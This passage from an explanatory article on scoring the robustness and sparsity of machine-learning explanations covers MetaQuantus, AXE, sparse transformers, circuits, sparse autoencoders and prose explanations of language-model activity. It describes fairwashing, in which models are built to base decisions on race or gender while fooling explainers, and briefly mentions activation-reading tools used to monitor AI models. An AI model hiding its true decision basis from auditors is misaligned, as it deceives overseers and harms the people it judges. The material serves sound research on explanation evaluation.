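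As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank, which ranks the explainers under every setting and averages the ranks. With three explainers, the ranks are 0 (best), 0.33 and 0.67 (worst), so indistinguishable explainers would each average 0.33. Across the four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41. LRP and KernelSHAP are practically tied. The gradient came last, although it had ranked first on three of the four datasets under the starting settings.

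The average rank still depends on which settings go into it, and someone could add several that favour the same explainer. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen set could make manipulation easier, and they leave robustness scores to future work. Averaging those scores over every radius isn't obviously right, because the radius should match the input changes that matter to the user. It is better to choose the main radius on that basis before seeing any results, then publish the scores at other radii as a check.

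### How MetaQuantus tests a score

A good score should also stay stable under minor disturbances and change under disruptive ones. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) tests this with a method called MetaQuantus, which disturbs either the input or the model's parameters, computes new explanations and scores them. A disturbance counts as minor if the predicted class stays the same and as disruptive if the class changes. For images, the noise added to each pixel is typically between −0.001 and 0.001 for minor disturbances and between 0 and 1 for disruptive ones.

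MetaQuantus then averages four results, each between 0 and 1:

- After a minor disturbance, the p-value of a statistical test comparing the old and new scores. A high value means the test found no systematic shift.
- After a minor disturbance, how often an explainer keeps its rank on an input.
- After a disruptive disturbance, one minus the p-value, so a clear shift counts as good.
- After a disruptive disturbance, how often the score gets worse.

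The next table gives the averages for two robustness scores and two sparsity scores. Customised MNIST consists of digits pasted onto photographs.

| Score tested | ImageNet | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Customised MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-sensitivity | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gini index | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Entropy | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

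As a control, Hedström and colleagues tested a fake score that always returned the same values, whatever the input, model or explanation. It passed both tests with minor disturbances and failed both with disruptive ones, for an average of 0.5. Entropy's result is barely higher. A score that involves random sampling can't reach a perfect 1. When two sets of scores differ only by chance, the p-value averages about 0.5, which limits the overall result to about 0.88. The local Lipschitz estimate's 0.74 on MNIST is therefore closer to the highest achievable result than it would be if the maximum were 1.

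Entropy lost points for two reasons. First, its p-values after minor disturbances were low, but this test is probably too harsh, because with hundreds of images it can detect shifts far too small to matter. The second reason is stronger, because disruptive disturbances made the score worse in at most 23% of cases on any dataset. However, minor disturbances left entropy's ranking of the explainers unchanged in at least 99.6% of cases on every dataset, which matters when choosing an explainer. Max-sensitivity kept the explainers' ranks in 92–94% of cases on ImageNet and 80–81% on MNIST.

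Faithfulness Correlation, a popular faithfulness score, did very badly by the same measure. It replaces random sets of pixels and checks whether their total weight matches the change in the output. On ImageNet, with three explainers, ranks stayed the same in about 34% of cases, compared with 33% expected by chance. These rankings are for single images, and averages over a dataset may be steadier, but the result is a strong argument against using the score to choose an explanation for one image.

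When Hedström and colleagues scrambled a network's parameters enough to change its predictions, max-sensitivity got worse in only 2% of cases on ImageNet and 1% on MNIST. The scrambled networks' explanations therefore usually scored as at least as robust as the originals. A scrambled network may respond more smoothly to its input, so this is not necessarily a fault in max-sensitivity, but it means that a good robustness score is no evidence of a good model. The local Lipschitz estimate got worse in 50% of cases on ImageNet and 79% on MNIST. The two formulas are so similar that a setting such as the radius probably explains the difference.

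MetaQuantus did not test the plain count of non-zero weights. On images, where nearly every pixel often has a non-zero weight, an exact count would hardly change and would probably score close to 0.5, like the fake score. It should do better with a threshold or on explanations with many exact zeros.

A high MetaQuantus result also doesn't show that a score measures what its name suggests, as Hedström and colleagues stress. For example, a score that counted an image's dark pixels would have nothing to do with the explanation, but it could still get a perfect result when only the input is disturbed, because slight noise would barely change the count and heavy noise would reduce it.

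### Three principles and the AXE score

Rawal and colleagues propose three principles for scoring explanations. Under *local contextualization*, an explanation should not always score higher for staying the same when the input changes. *Model relativism* applies the same rule to changes in the model. Under *on-manifold evaluation*, the model's behaviour on inputs unlike the real data should not affect the score.

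Their case against PGI and similar scores rests on the third principle. Many scores invent inputs n around a real input x and measure how badly the explanation φ predicts the model's output there:

$$\sum_{n\in\mathcal N_x}F\bigl(f(n),\ f(x)+\phi(x)\cdot(n-x)\bigr)$$

Here F is a measure of error and $\mathcal N_x$ is the set of invented inputs. For any choice of F and $\mathcal N_x$, some explanation minimises this sum, so an explainer that returns it gets the best score by definition. With squared errors and Gaussian noise, that explanation is a form of LIME, which becomes the gradient as the noise shrinks. If the invented inputs replace features with their averages and have suitable weights, it is SHAP. The comparison then mostly shows which explainer is based on the same assumptions as the score. This is a convincing warning against choosing the invented inputs for convenience. The argument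 is weaker when the user cares about particular changes, because the explanation's purpose is then to predict their effects.

AXE uses only real inputs. For each one, it takes the n features with the largest absolute weights and finds the k inputs most similar on those features. It then uses the model's predictions for those k inputs to guess the model's prediction for the original input. The score is the share of correct guesses. For the diabetic patient whose explanations disagreed, with n = 4 and k = 5, SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4. With five neighbours, the gap between SHAP and Integrated Gradients is a difference of one neighbour.

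Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models built to mislead explainers, a practice known as fairwashing. Each model based its decisions on race or gender for real data but behaved differently on the unrealistic inputs that LIME or SHAP generate, so that the explainer would name a harmless feature instead. AXE scored the correct explanation above the false one for all ten models, while PGI failed to do so for three and PGU for seven. On a German credit dataset, for example, AXE scored the correct explanation 1.00 and the false one 0.68 for a model designed to fool LIME. The test suited AXE because a single feature determined each model's decisions and each explanation named a single most important feature.

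AXE can do worse when a decision depends on two features. Suppose the lender approves anyone whose score is at least 10, so savings or income must be at least 5. An applicant with savings of 4 and income of 3 is refused, and both the gradient and SHAP rank savings first. With n = 1, AXE looks at other people with savings of about 4. If incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 10, half of these people were approved because of their income, so AXE's guess is no better than chance. With n = 2 and both amounts included, AXE guesses correctly. AXE also can't distinguish between features that contain the same information. If income and taxable income are always equal, an explanation that names the wrong one gets the same AXE score.

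Rawal and colleagues did not apply their principles to robustness or sparsity, but it is easy to see how they would apply.

| Principle | Robustness | Non-zero fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Local contextualization | Violated within the radius, where no change is always best | Not violated, but a constant explanation can still get the best score |
| Model relativism | Violated, since a constant explanation is perfect for every model | Not violated, but the score ignores the model |
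| On-manifold evaluation | Violated by random noise, but not by comparisons between real inputs | Satisfied, since the score needs no other inputs |

The first objection is weaker if the radius is so small that the model should treat all the inputs alike. The second is more serious. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, consider models that make similar predictions in different ways. Explanations are useful for choosing between such models only if they reveal the difference, which neither robustness nor sparsity measures. If fairwashing makes an explainer name the same harmless feature for everyone, the explanation is false but gets excellent scores on both, because it is perfectly robust and has only one non-zero weight.

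The two scores are useful for finding explanations that need attention. If an explanation reverses when savings change by $100, someone should find out why before showing it to an applicant. AXE could miss that problem, because savings and income may predict the decision equally well near the tie. Similarly, a list of 300 weights may be highly predictive and still too long to read. But this doesn't justify choosing the explainer with the best score, and the fairwashing example shows that passing both tests is not evidence that an explanation is correct.

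### How well the scores agree

Evaluations now commonly measure both robustness and sparsity. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) scores six explainers on robustness, the number of weights above a threshold and the Gini index. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) includes average sensitivity, max-sensitivity and entropy. Robustness and sparsity scores measure different properties, so they need not agree. Disagreement is a problem when two scores are supposed to measure the same property.

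Robustness scores may agree fairly well, as the maximum and the average did in DocXEval. Faithfulness scores agree less. In an example from Hedström and colleagues, the gradient ranked first of three explainers on one score and last on another. They also found that scores of the same property tend to react similarly to the disturbances in MetaQuantus, though the correlations varied greatly. Even scores that react similarly can rank explainers differently. Sarpong and Commey conclude that benchmarks often disagree. They suggest finding out which properties people want in an explanation and whether those properties make it more useful.

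Averaging many scores into one overall rank hides these disagreements. *VARSHAP* (2025) introduces a variant of SHAP based on variance and compares it with SHAP and LIME on nine scores, three each for faithfulness, robustness and complexity. It reports both an aggregate ranking and one for each score, and VARSHAP leads on complexity. The separate rankings are more informative than the aggregate. Entropy and the Gini index both reward concentrated weights, so an aggregate that includes both counts much the same quality twice.

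A property of the explanation is also easy to mistake for a property of the model. The description of *xai_evals* (2025), a software package that counts non-zero weights, suggests that a high count means the model relies on many features. But the gradient and SHAP give different counts for the same loan applicant, so the count doesn't show how many features the model uses. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) proposes a new robustness score because existing ones don't distinguish a weak explainer from a weak network. Until such scores are established, a comparison of explainers should at least use the same model throughout.

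### What to report

A results table needs enough detail for a reader to repeat the evaluation and see what could change the order:

- **Model and explainers:** the model's accuracy, each explainer's settings, any cap on the number of features, and the software version. Quantus warns that its implementations may differ from the original authors' versions.
- **Input changes:** the radius and its units, the type of noise, the number of neighbours, and how often the predicted class changed.
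- **Comparison:** the distance between explanations, any rescaling, and whether the weights keep their signs.
- **Sparsity:** the threshold for zero, the unit counted, and the total number of features.
- **Spread:** the number of inputs, with the median, mean and worst score.
- **Controls:** scores for a constant, a reshuffled and a relabelled explanation.
- **Faithfulness:** at least one score that compares the explanation with the model.
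- **Other settings:** the order of the explainers under each one, especially any that reverse it.

The example below uses the original loan model, without the deduction for age. Savings and income add up to 10 for every applicant, and the gap between them is spread evenly from −5 to 5. Max-sensitivity covers changes in savings and income within a ball of radius 0.1, and "relative" means divided by the length of the original explanation. The smoothed gradient varies the gap by up to 0.5 in each direction. The last column measures faithfulness as the average fall in the model's output when we keep only the top feature and count the others as zero. All values are exact, so there is no sampling error.

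| Explanation | Relative max-sensitivity: median | Mean | Worst | Mean without rescaling | Mean non-zero fraction | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0.040 | 1.41 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Smoothed gradient | 0 | 0.028 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0 |
| SHAP | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Control: always savings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| Control: gradient, reshuffled for every input | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 0.20 | 8.5 |
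| Control: gradient, relabelled once | 0 | 0.040 | 1.41 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 12.5 |

SHAP is the most robust of the three real explainers by the mean and the worst case, but the least robust by the median. Without rescaling, its mean is the worst of the three. The gradient is more robust than SHAP for 97% of applicants, but its explanation completely reverses for the other 3%. A lender who wants to avoid giving anyone a reversed explanation would do better with SHAP, though its explanations have a second non-zero weight. SHAP has the highest non-zero fraction at any threshold up to 20% of the largest weight, so this disadvantage doesn't depend on which threshold in that range the evaluator uses.

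## Applying both scores to language models

A word-level explanation of a language model gives each word a weight. Text cannot be changed by a small numerical amount such as 0.1, and an edit may change the number of words, so the evaluator has to decide which edits count as small and which weights to compare. Word weights also show little about how a large model combines words. Researchers therefore also explain models through their parameters, their internal activity or a description in prose, and each kind of explanation needs its own rule for what to count.

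Suppose the lender's language model reads a loan officer's note, "Steady income but little savings", and predicts whether the applicant will repay. An explainer gives "steady" a weight of 0.3, "income" 0.4, "but" 0, "little" −0.2 and "savings" 0.1.

### Which edits count as small

A typing error such as "savigns" may change a language model's input more than it appears to. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a misspelled word often splits into several fragments that rarely appeared together in the model's training data. Some typing errors also produce another real word. For example, one wrong letter turns "not" into "now", and an explanation that stayed the same after that change would probably be wrong.

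Synonyms avoid the spelling problem, but whether one fits depends on context. A thesaurus may list both "stable" and "firm" for "steady", but only "stable" works in the note. A second language model can suggest replacements, but someone should read a sample of the edited texts.

A paraphrase such as "Earns a regular salary but has put hardly anything aside", which shares only the word "but" with the original, tests whether the explanation depends on the exact wording. The result is harder to judge, though, because the model may rely on different words in the paraphrase, in which case the weights should change. With any of these edits, the evaluator should also check that the model's output has stayed about the same.

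One advantage of text over images and tables is that the number of possible small edits is finite, so the evaluator can sometimes try them all. A note of 20 words with five acceptable synonyms for each has 100 versions that differ in one word. Explaining every version gives the exact max-sensitivity for one-word swaps, whereas random sampling would give only a lower bound. If each explanation takes 1,000 runs of the model, explaining them all takes about 100,000 runs. Allowing two swaps adds 4,750 versions, so an exact answer soon requires too much computation.

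If the model writes text instead of choosing a class, the evaluator also has to choose one output to explain and keep it the same for every edited input. This could be the probability that the next word is "approve", or the probability of one particular reply. If the evaluator instead explains whatever new reply the model writes after each edit, the explanations describe different outputs, and comparing them is a poor measure of robustness.

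### How to match the words

Comparing the first weight with the first, the second with the second and so on works for a one-word swap. It fails as soon as an edit adds or removes a word, because every later word shifts. Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI*, match identical words instead. Their average-difference score for an original text x with K words and an edited text x′ is

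$$\mathrm{AD}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl|\phi_k(x)-r_k\,\phi_k(x')\bigr|$$

where r_k is 1 if word k appears in both texts and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score means a more robust explanation.

The formula handles synonyms badly. Suppose we replace "steady" with "stable", and the explainer gives "stable" the same weight of 0.3 and doesn't change the other weights. The explanation hasn't changed in any way that matters, but "steady" is missing from the new text, so the formula counts its whole weight as a change and gives 0.3/5 = 0.06. If the explainer had given "stable" a weight of −0.9, the score would still be 0.06, because the formula doesn't use the new word's weight.

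The evaluator made the edit and can record which word replaced which. The two cases then score 0 and 1.2/5 = 0.24. With this record, the evaluator can also match each "but" to its counterpart when the word occurs twice. A deleted word has no counterpart, so it makes sense to average over only the words that remain. For a paraphrase, the evaluator can add up the weights within each phrase and compare the totals for phrases with the same meaning. For example, the total for "little savings", −0.1, can be compared with the total for "has put hardly anything aside".

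Typing errors complicate the robustness test when the explainer gives each word fragment its own weight. Saifullah and colleagues average the weights of a word's fragments so that long words don't get extra importance. Suppose "income" is one token with a weight of 0.4, and a misspelling splits it into two fragments with weights of 0.2 each. The average falls from 0.4 to 0.2, so the explanation appears to have changed, even though the sum is still 0.4. Averaging does no harm in their own robustness test, which leaves the words unchanged, but a test with typing errors should use the sum.

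### Results for text classifiers

Mersha and colleagues applied the average-difference score to five explainers and five classifiers related to BERT, an early language model. The classifiers had between 14.5 million and 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the sentiment of film reviews and tweets. One of the explainers uses the model's attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each word when it processes another. The table gives results for the smallest and the largest model.

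| Explainer | Reviews, smallest | Reviews, largest | Tweets, smallest | Tweets, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| LIME | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| SHAP | 0.036 | 0.214 | 0.026 | 0.197 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.211 | 0.441 | 0.093 | 0.439 |
| LRP | 0.321 | 0.912 | 0.339 | 0.822 |

Every explainer was less robust on the largest model than on the smallest. The differences between explainers are harder to interpret because the formula doesn't rescale the weights. Attention weights normally sum to 1, so in a review of 200 words the average change per word cannot exceed 2/200 = 0.01, even if all the attention moves to other words. A score of 0.007 is therefore no evidence of a stable explanation. For a tweet of 15 words the limit is 0.13, so the score of 0.005 is stronger evidence of stability.

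The attention explanations also hardly depended on which class they were explaining. On another score, which measures how much the explanations of the positive and negative classes differ, attention got 0.04 and LRP got 0.94 for reviews on the largest model. Attention's good robustness may come partly from this insensitivity, which also makes a constant explanation robust.

Mersha and colleagues list masking, synonyms and deletion as possible edits but publish only one robustness figure for each combination of explainer, model and dataset. A separate figure for each type of edit would be more useful, since an explainer could be robust to synonyms but not to typing errors.

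### Setting most of the model's parameters to zero

In work on language models, "weight" also refers to the parameters that a network learns in training, each of which sets the strength of one connection. The number of non-zero parameters is a property of the model and doesn't depend on any explainer. The text below uses "parameter" for the model's weights.

| What we count | What a zero means |
|---|---|
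| Weights in an explanation | The explainer gave this word no credit |
| Parameters in a model | The model has no such connection |
| Connections in a circuit | The task doesn't need this connection |
| Active features in a sparse autoencoder | The feature is absent from the model's current activity |

In an ordinary network, nearly all parameters are non-zero, and each neuron connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the standard design for language models, on Python code while limiting the number of connections. After every training step, they kept the parameters with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to exactly zero. For example, if a matrix may keep half of its entries, 0.9, −0.7, 0.05 and −0.02 become 0.9, −0.7, 0 and 0. Training begins with all parameters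 in use and gradually lowers the share that may remain. In the sparsest models, about 1 parameter in 1,000 was non-zero. Because the zeros are exact, they can be counted without choosing a threshold.

The researchers then looked for circuits, the smallest parts of a model that can do a given task. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm removed as many neurons and other internal units as it could while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. It replaced each removed unit's activity with that unit's average over the training text. The sparse model's circuits had roughly a sixteenth as many connections as those of an ordinary "dense" model that predicted code equally well.

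The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections, and a person can check every step. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention step then copies the type of mark to the place where the string ends.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability. Making a model sparser at a fixed total size gave simpler circuits but worse predictions. Making it larger with the same number of non-zero parameters improved both. So far they have not gone beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters while keeping the circuits easy to interpret, and they consider such models unlikely ever to reach the frontier. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* likewise gives the computation needed for training as the main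 drawback, and the certainty that few connections exist as the main advantage.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Counting the connections in a circuit, like counting the non-zero weights in an explanation, doesn't test whether the account is true. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on simple English sentences. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but only some of them did on the third. However, the pruning algorithm could find circuits for behaviour that the model didn't have.

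One test used a nonsense task in which the circuit had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". About 30 units were enough for an accuracy above 95%, compared with about 10 for the sensible version with "he" and "she". Removing the right units can evidently create a new mechanism from parts of the old one.

Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun has to match the gender of the first name. In the examples used for pruning, the two names always had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits then failed almost completely on sentences with two names of the same gender. The whole model got 81% of those sentences right, so it can't have been relying on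 the rule these circuits used.

Drori replaced the removed activity with zero instead of the average because this gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that the average would have given more faithful ones. The problem lies in the pruning and doesn't show that training sparse models is a mistake, but it does mean that a circuit should make correct predictions about the whole model. A good example is Gao and colleagues' circuit for matching brackets, which tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and cause errors. The whole model did make those errors, and so did dense models of similar ability.

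### Testing one parameter at a time

A circuit covers only one task, and its parameters may do something else in other texts. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short description can specify when a single parameter matters across the training data. They set the parameter to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They gave those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 small Python functions. Each function predicts whether the parameter matters at each position in a text.

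To score a function f, they switched the parameter off everywhere except where f says it matters. Let $L_0$ be the loss of the unchanged model, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the parameter, and $L_f$ the loss with the parameter active only where f is true. Then

$$\mathrm{recovery}(f)=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}$$

The inverse is the same quantity with the parameter active only where f is false. The final score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse. Suppose removing a parameter raises the loss by 0.0010. If the increase is 0.0001 with the parameter active only where f is true, the recovery is 0.9. If the increase is 0.0008 with the parameter active only where f is false, the inverse is 0.2. The score is then the smaller of 0.9 and 0.8, which is 0.8. The pass mark was 0.75. f was allowed to be true at no more than half of all positions, because a function that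 is always true would have a recovery of 1.

One parameter passed with a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%. It mattered only at the words "import" and "from". The next table gives the share of sampled non-zero parameters that passed in each model.

| Model | Text used to write the function | New text | Average over ten more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
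| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The last column is the strictest because it requires the average score to be reliably above what an uninterpretable parameter would get. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim call these parameters "robust", which here means that the description held on fresh text. They didn't make small edits to the same text. The range in their abstract, 12 to 31%, doesn't match any of the columns.

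Drori's two models give the cleanest comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. Sparsity raised the share about sixfold, from 1.5% to 9.6%. But roughly 85% of the non-zero parameters in one sparse model and 90% in the other still failed.

The paper also concludes that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, which is true only if zeros count as explained. In a model with a million parameters, of which 1% are non-zero, a pass rate of 15% leaves 8,500 of the 10,000 non-zero parameters without an explanation. Counting the 990,000 zeros as successes raises the success rate to 99.15%. Similarly, adding unused columns to a table makes an explanation look better by lowering its non-zero fraction.

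A parameter that fails the test may still have a simple role. The functions mostly looked at one to three neighbouring tokens, so they couldn't easily express a condition such as "inside a quotation". Using a different language model to write them changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same. Many parameters also had effects too small to measure reliably. About a quarter of the parameters with large effects passed in the sparse models. Passing the test shows only the contexts in which a parameter matters, not what it does in them.

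### Counting active features in a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder, like the one in the clinical study by Mamalakis and colleagues, is a second network that describes a dense model's internal activity without retraining the model. For the activity h at one token, usually thousands of numbers, one common version computes

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}(W_e h+b),\qquad \hat h=W_d z+c$$

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero, so the non-zero entries of z mark the active features. Training brings the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h. Researchers use these features instead of individual neurons because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

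The sparsity score is the number of active features. With TopK, this number equals k, which the developer chose. As with LIME's cap, it is better to hold k fixed and compare something else, here the reconstruction error. An active feature may also have no influence on the output. To explain an output, one can multiply each feature's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that feature, then apply both scores to the resulting vector of weights.

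To test robustness, an evaluator can edit the text and check which features stay active. If 32 features are active each time and 24 of them are the same, the overlap is 24 out of the 40 that were active at least once, or 0.6. A near-tie between the 32nd and 33rd strongest features can change the overlap without any real change in the model, so the comparison should also include how strongly each feature is active. It also helps to measure the change in h, because if h barely moved but many features switched, the autoencoder is the likely cause.

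The evaluator should also average only over positions from the edit onwards. In models that process text from left to right, the activity at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If the edit changes the last word of a 20-word note, the features at the first 19 words can't change, so the average score over the whole note would be at least 0.95 however unstable the features are.

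If people will see an explanation computed from the features, the explanation needs testing too, because the autoencoder in the clinical study made only one of two explainers more robust.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right mechanism either. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies a related tool that uses sparse features to imitate the computation across several layers. In a toy model with a known circuit, the tool could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. It reproduced the model's behaviour, but the explanation left out the intermediate steps.

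Training a second network may also be unnecessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the neurons in a language model's ordinary processing layers give descriptions as sparse as an autoencoder's features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons are understandable even in models with trillions of parameters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a related result from Goodfire, where Cammarata works, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. That suggests few neurons matter at any moment, but a small average increase could hide serious damage on rare inputs.

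These findings are consistent with the pass rates of about 1% for single parameters in dense models, because a neuron may have a clear role even if it adds up thousands of tiny contributions that mean little individually. Whether a dense model looks interpretable can therefore depend on whether neurons or parameters are the unit being examined.

### Explanations in prose

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain fully how networks work. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Tools that translate internal activity into text are a large part of the new effort. Anthropic already uses them in monitoring,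 although Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one such tool. A language model receives the activity h at one token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. A second model sees only those paragraphs and tries to reconstruct h. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which they measure as

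$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb E\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

where h̄ is the average activity. FVE stands for the fraction of variance explained. It is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average and 1 for a perfect one. The tools in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

FVE needs no labels and compares the explanation with the model's activity, so it can serve as a faithfulness score. But it doesn't require every statement in the explanation to be true. For instance, if the input text mentions a historical dynasty, the explanation might name a king from that dynasty who doesn't appear in the text. Naming him may help the reconstruction almost as much as a correct detail would.

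Prose has no weights, so a sparsity score could count separate claims instead. A word count would penalise a clear sentence for being longer than a vague one. One could also delete claims and measure how much the second model's reconstruction error rises. If removing two of five claims raises the error only from 0.30 to 0.31, the other three carry nearly all the information. However, the second model was not trained on shortened explanations, so part of any increase may come from the unfamiliar format.

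To measure robustness, an evaluator could make a small edit to the input and check what share of the explanation's claims remain. A person or another language model would have to judge whether differently worded claims mean the same thing. The evaluator could avoid that judgement by running both explanations through the reconstructor and measuring the distance between the results, but this could miss a changed detail, such as which king is named. The model that writes the explanations also picks its words partly at random, so, as with LIME, the evaluator needs to rerun it on the unchanged text to see how much the explanations vary without an edit.

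Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims which recur in the explanations of several adjacent tokens are more likely to be true, which is some evidence that stable claims deserve more trust. Moving to the next token is a small change similar to editing the text, though not the same. However, a claim can also recur because it is too general to be wrong. For example, "This is an English text" would recur after almost any edit, but an auditor would learn nothing from it.

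A stronger check is to change the explanation and see whether the model's behaviour follows. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, was finishing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The explanation of its activity at the end of that line suggested that it was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit in the explanation with a mouse, changed related words such as "carrot", and reconstructed the activity from both versions. They then added the difference to the model's own activity. At a sufficient strength, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the change worked only about half the time.
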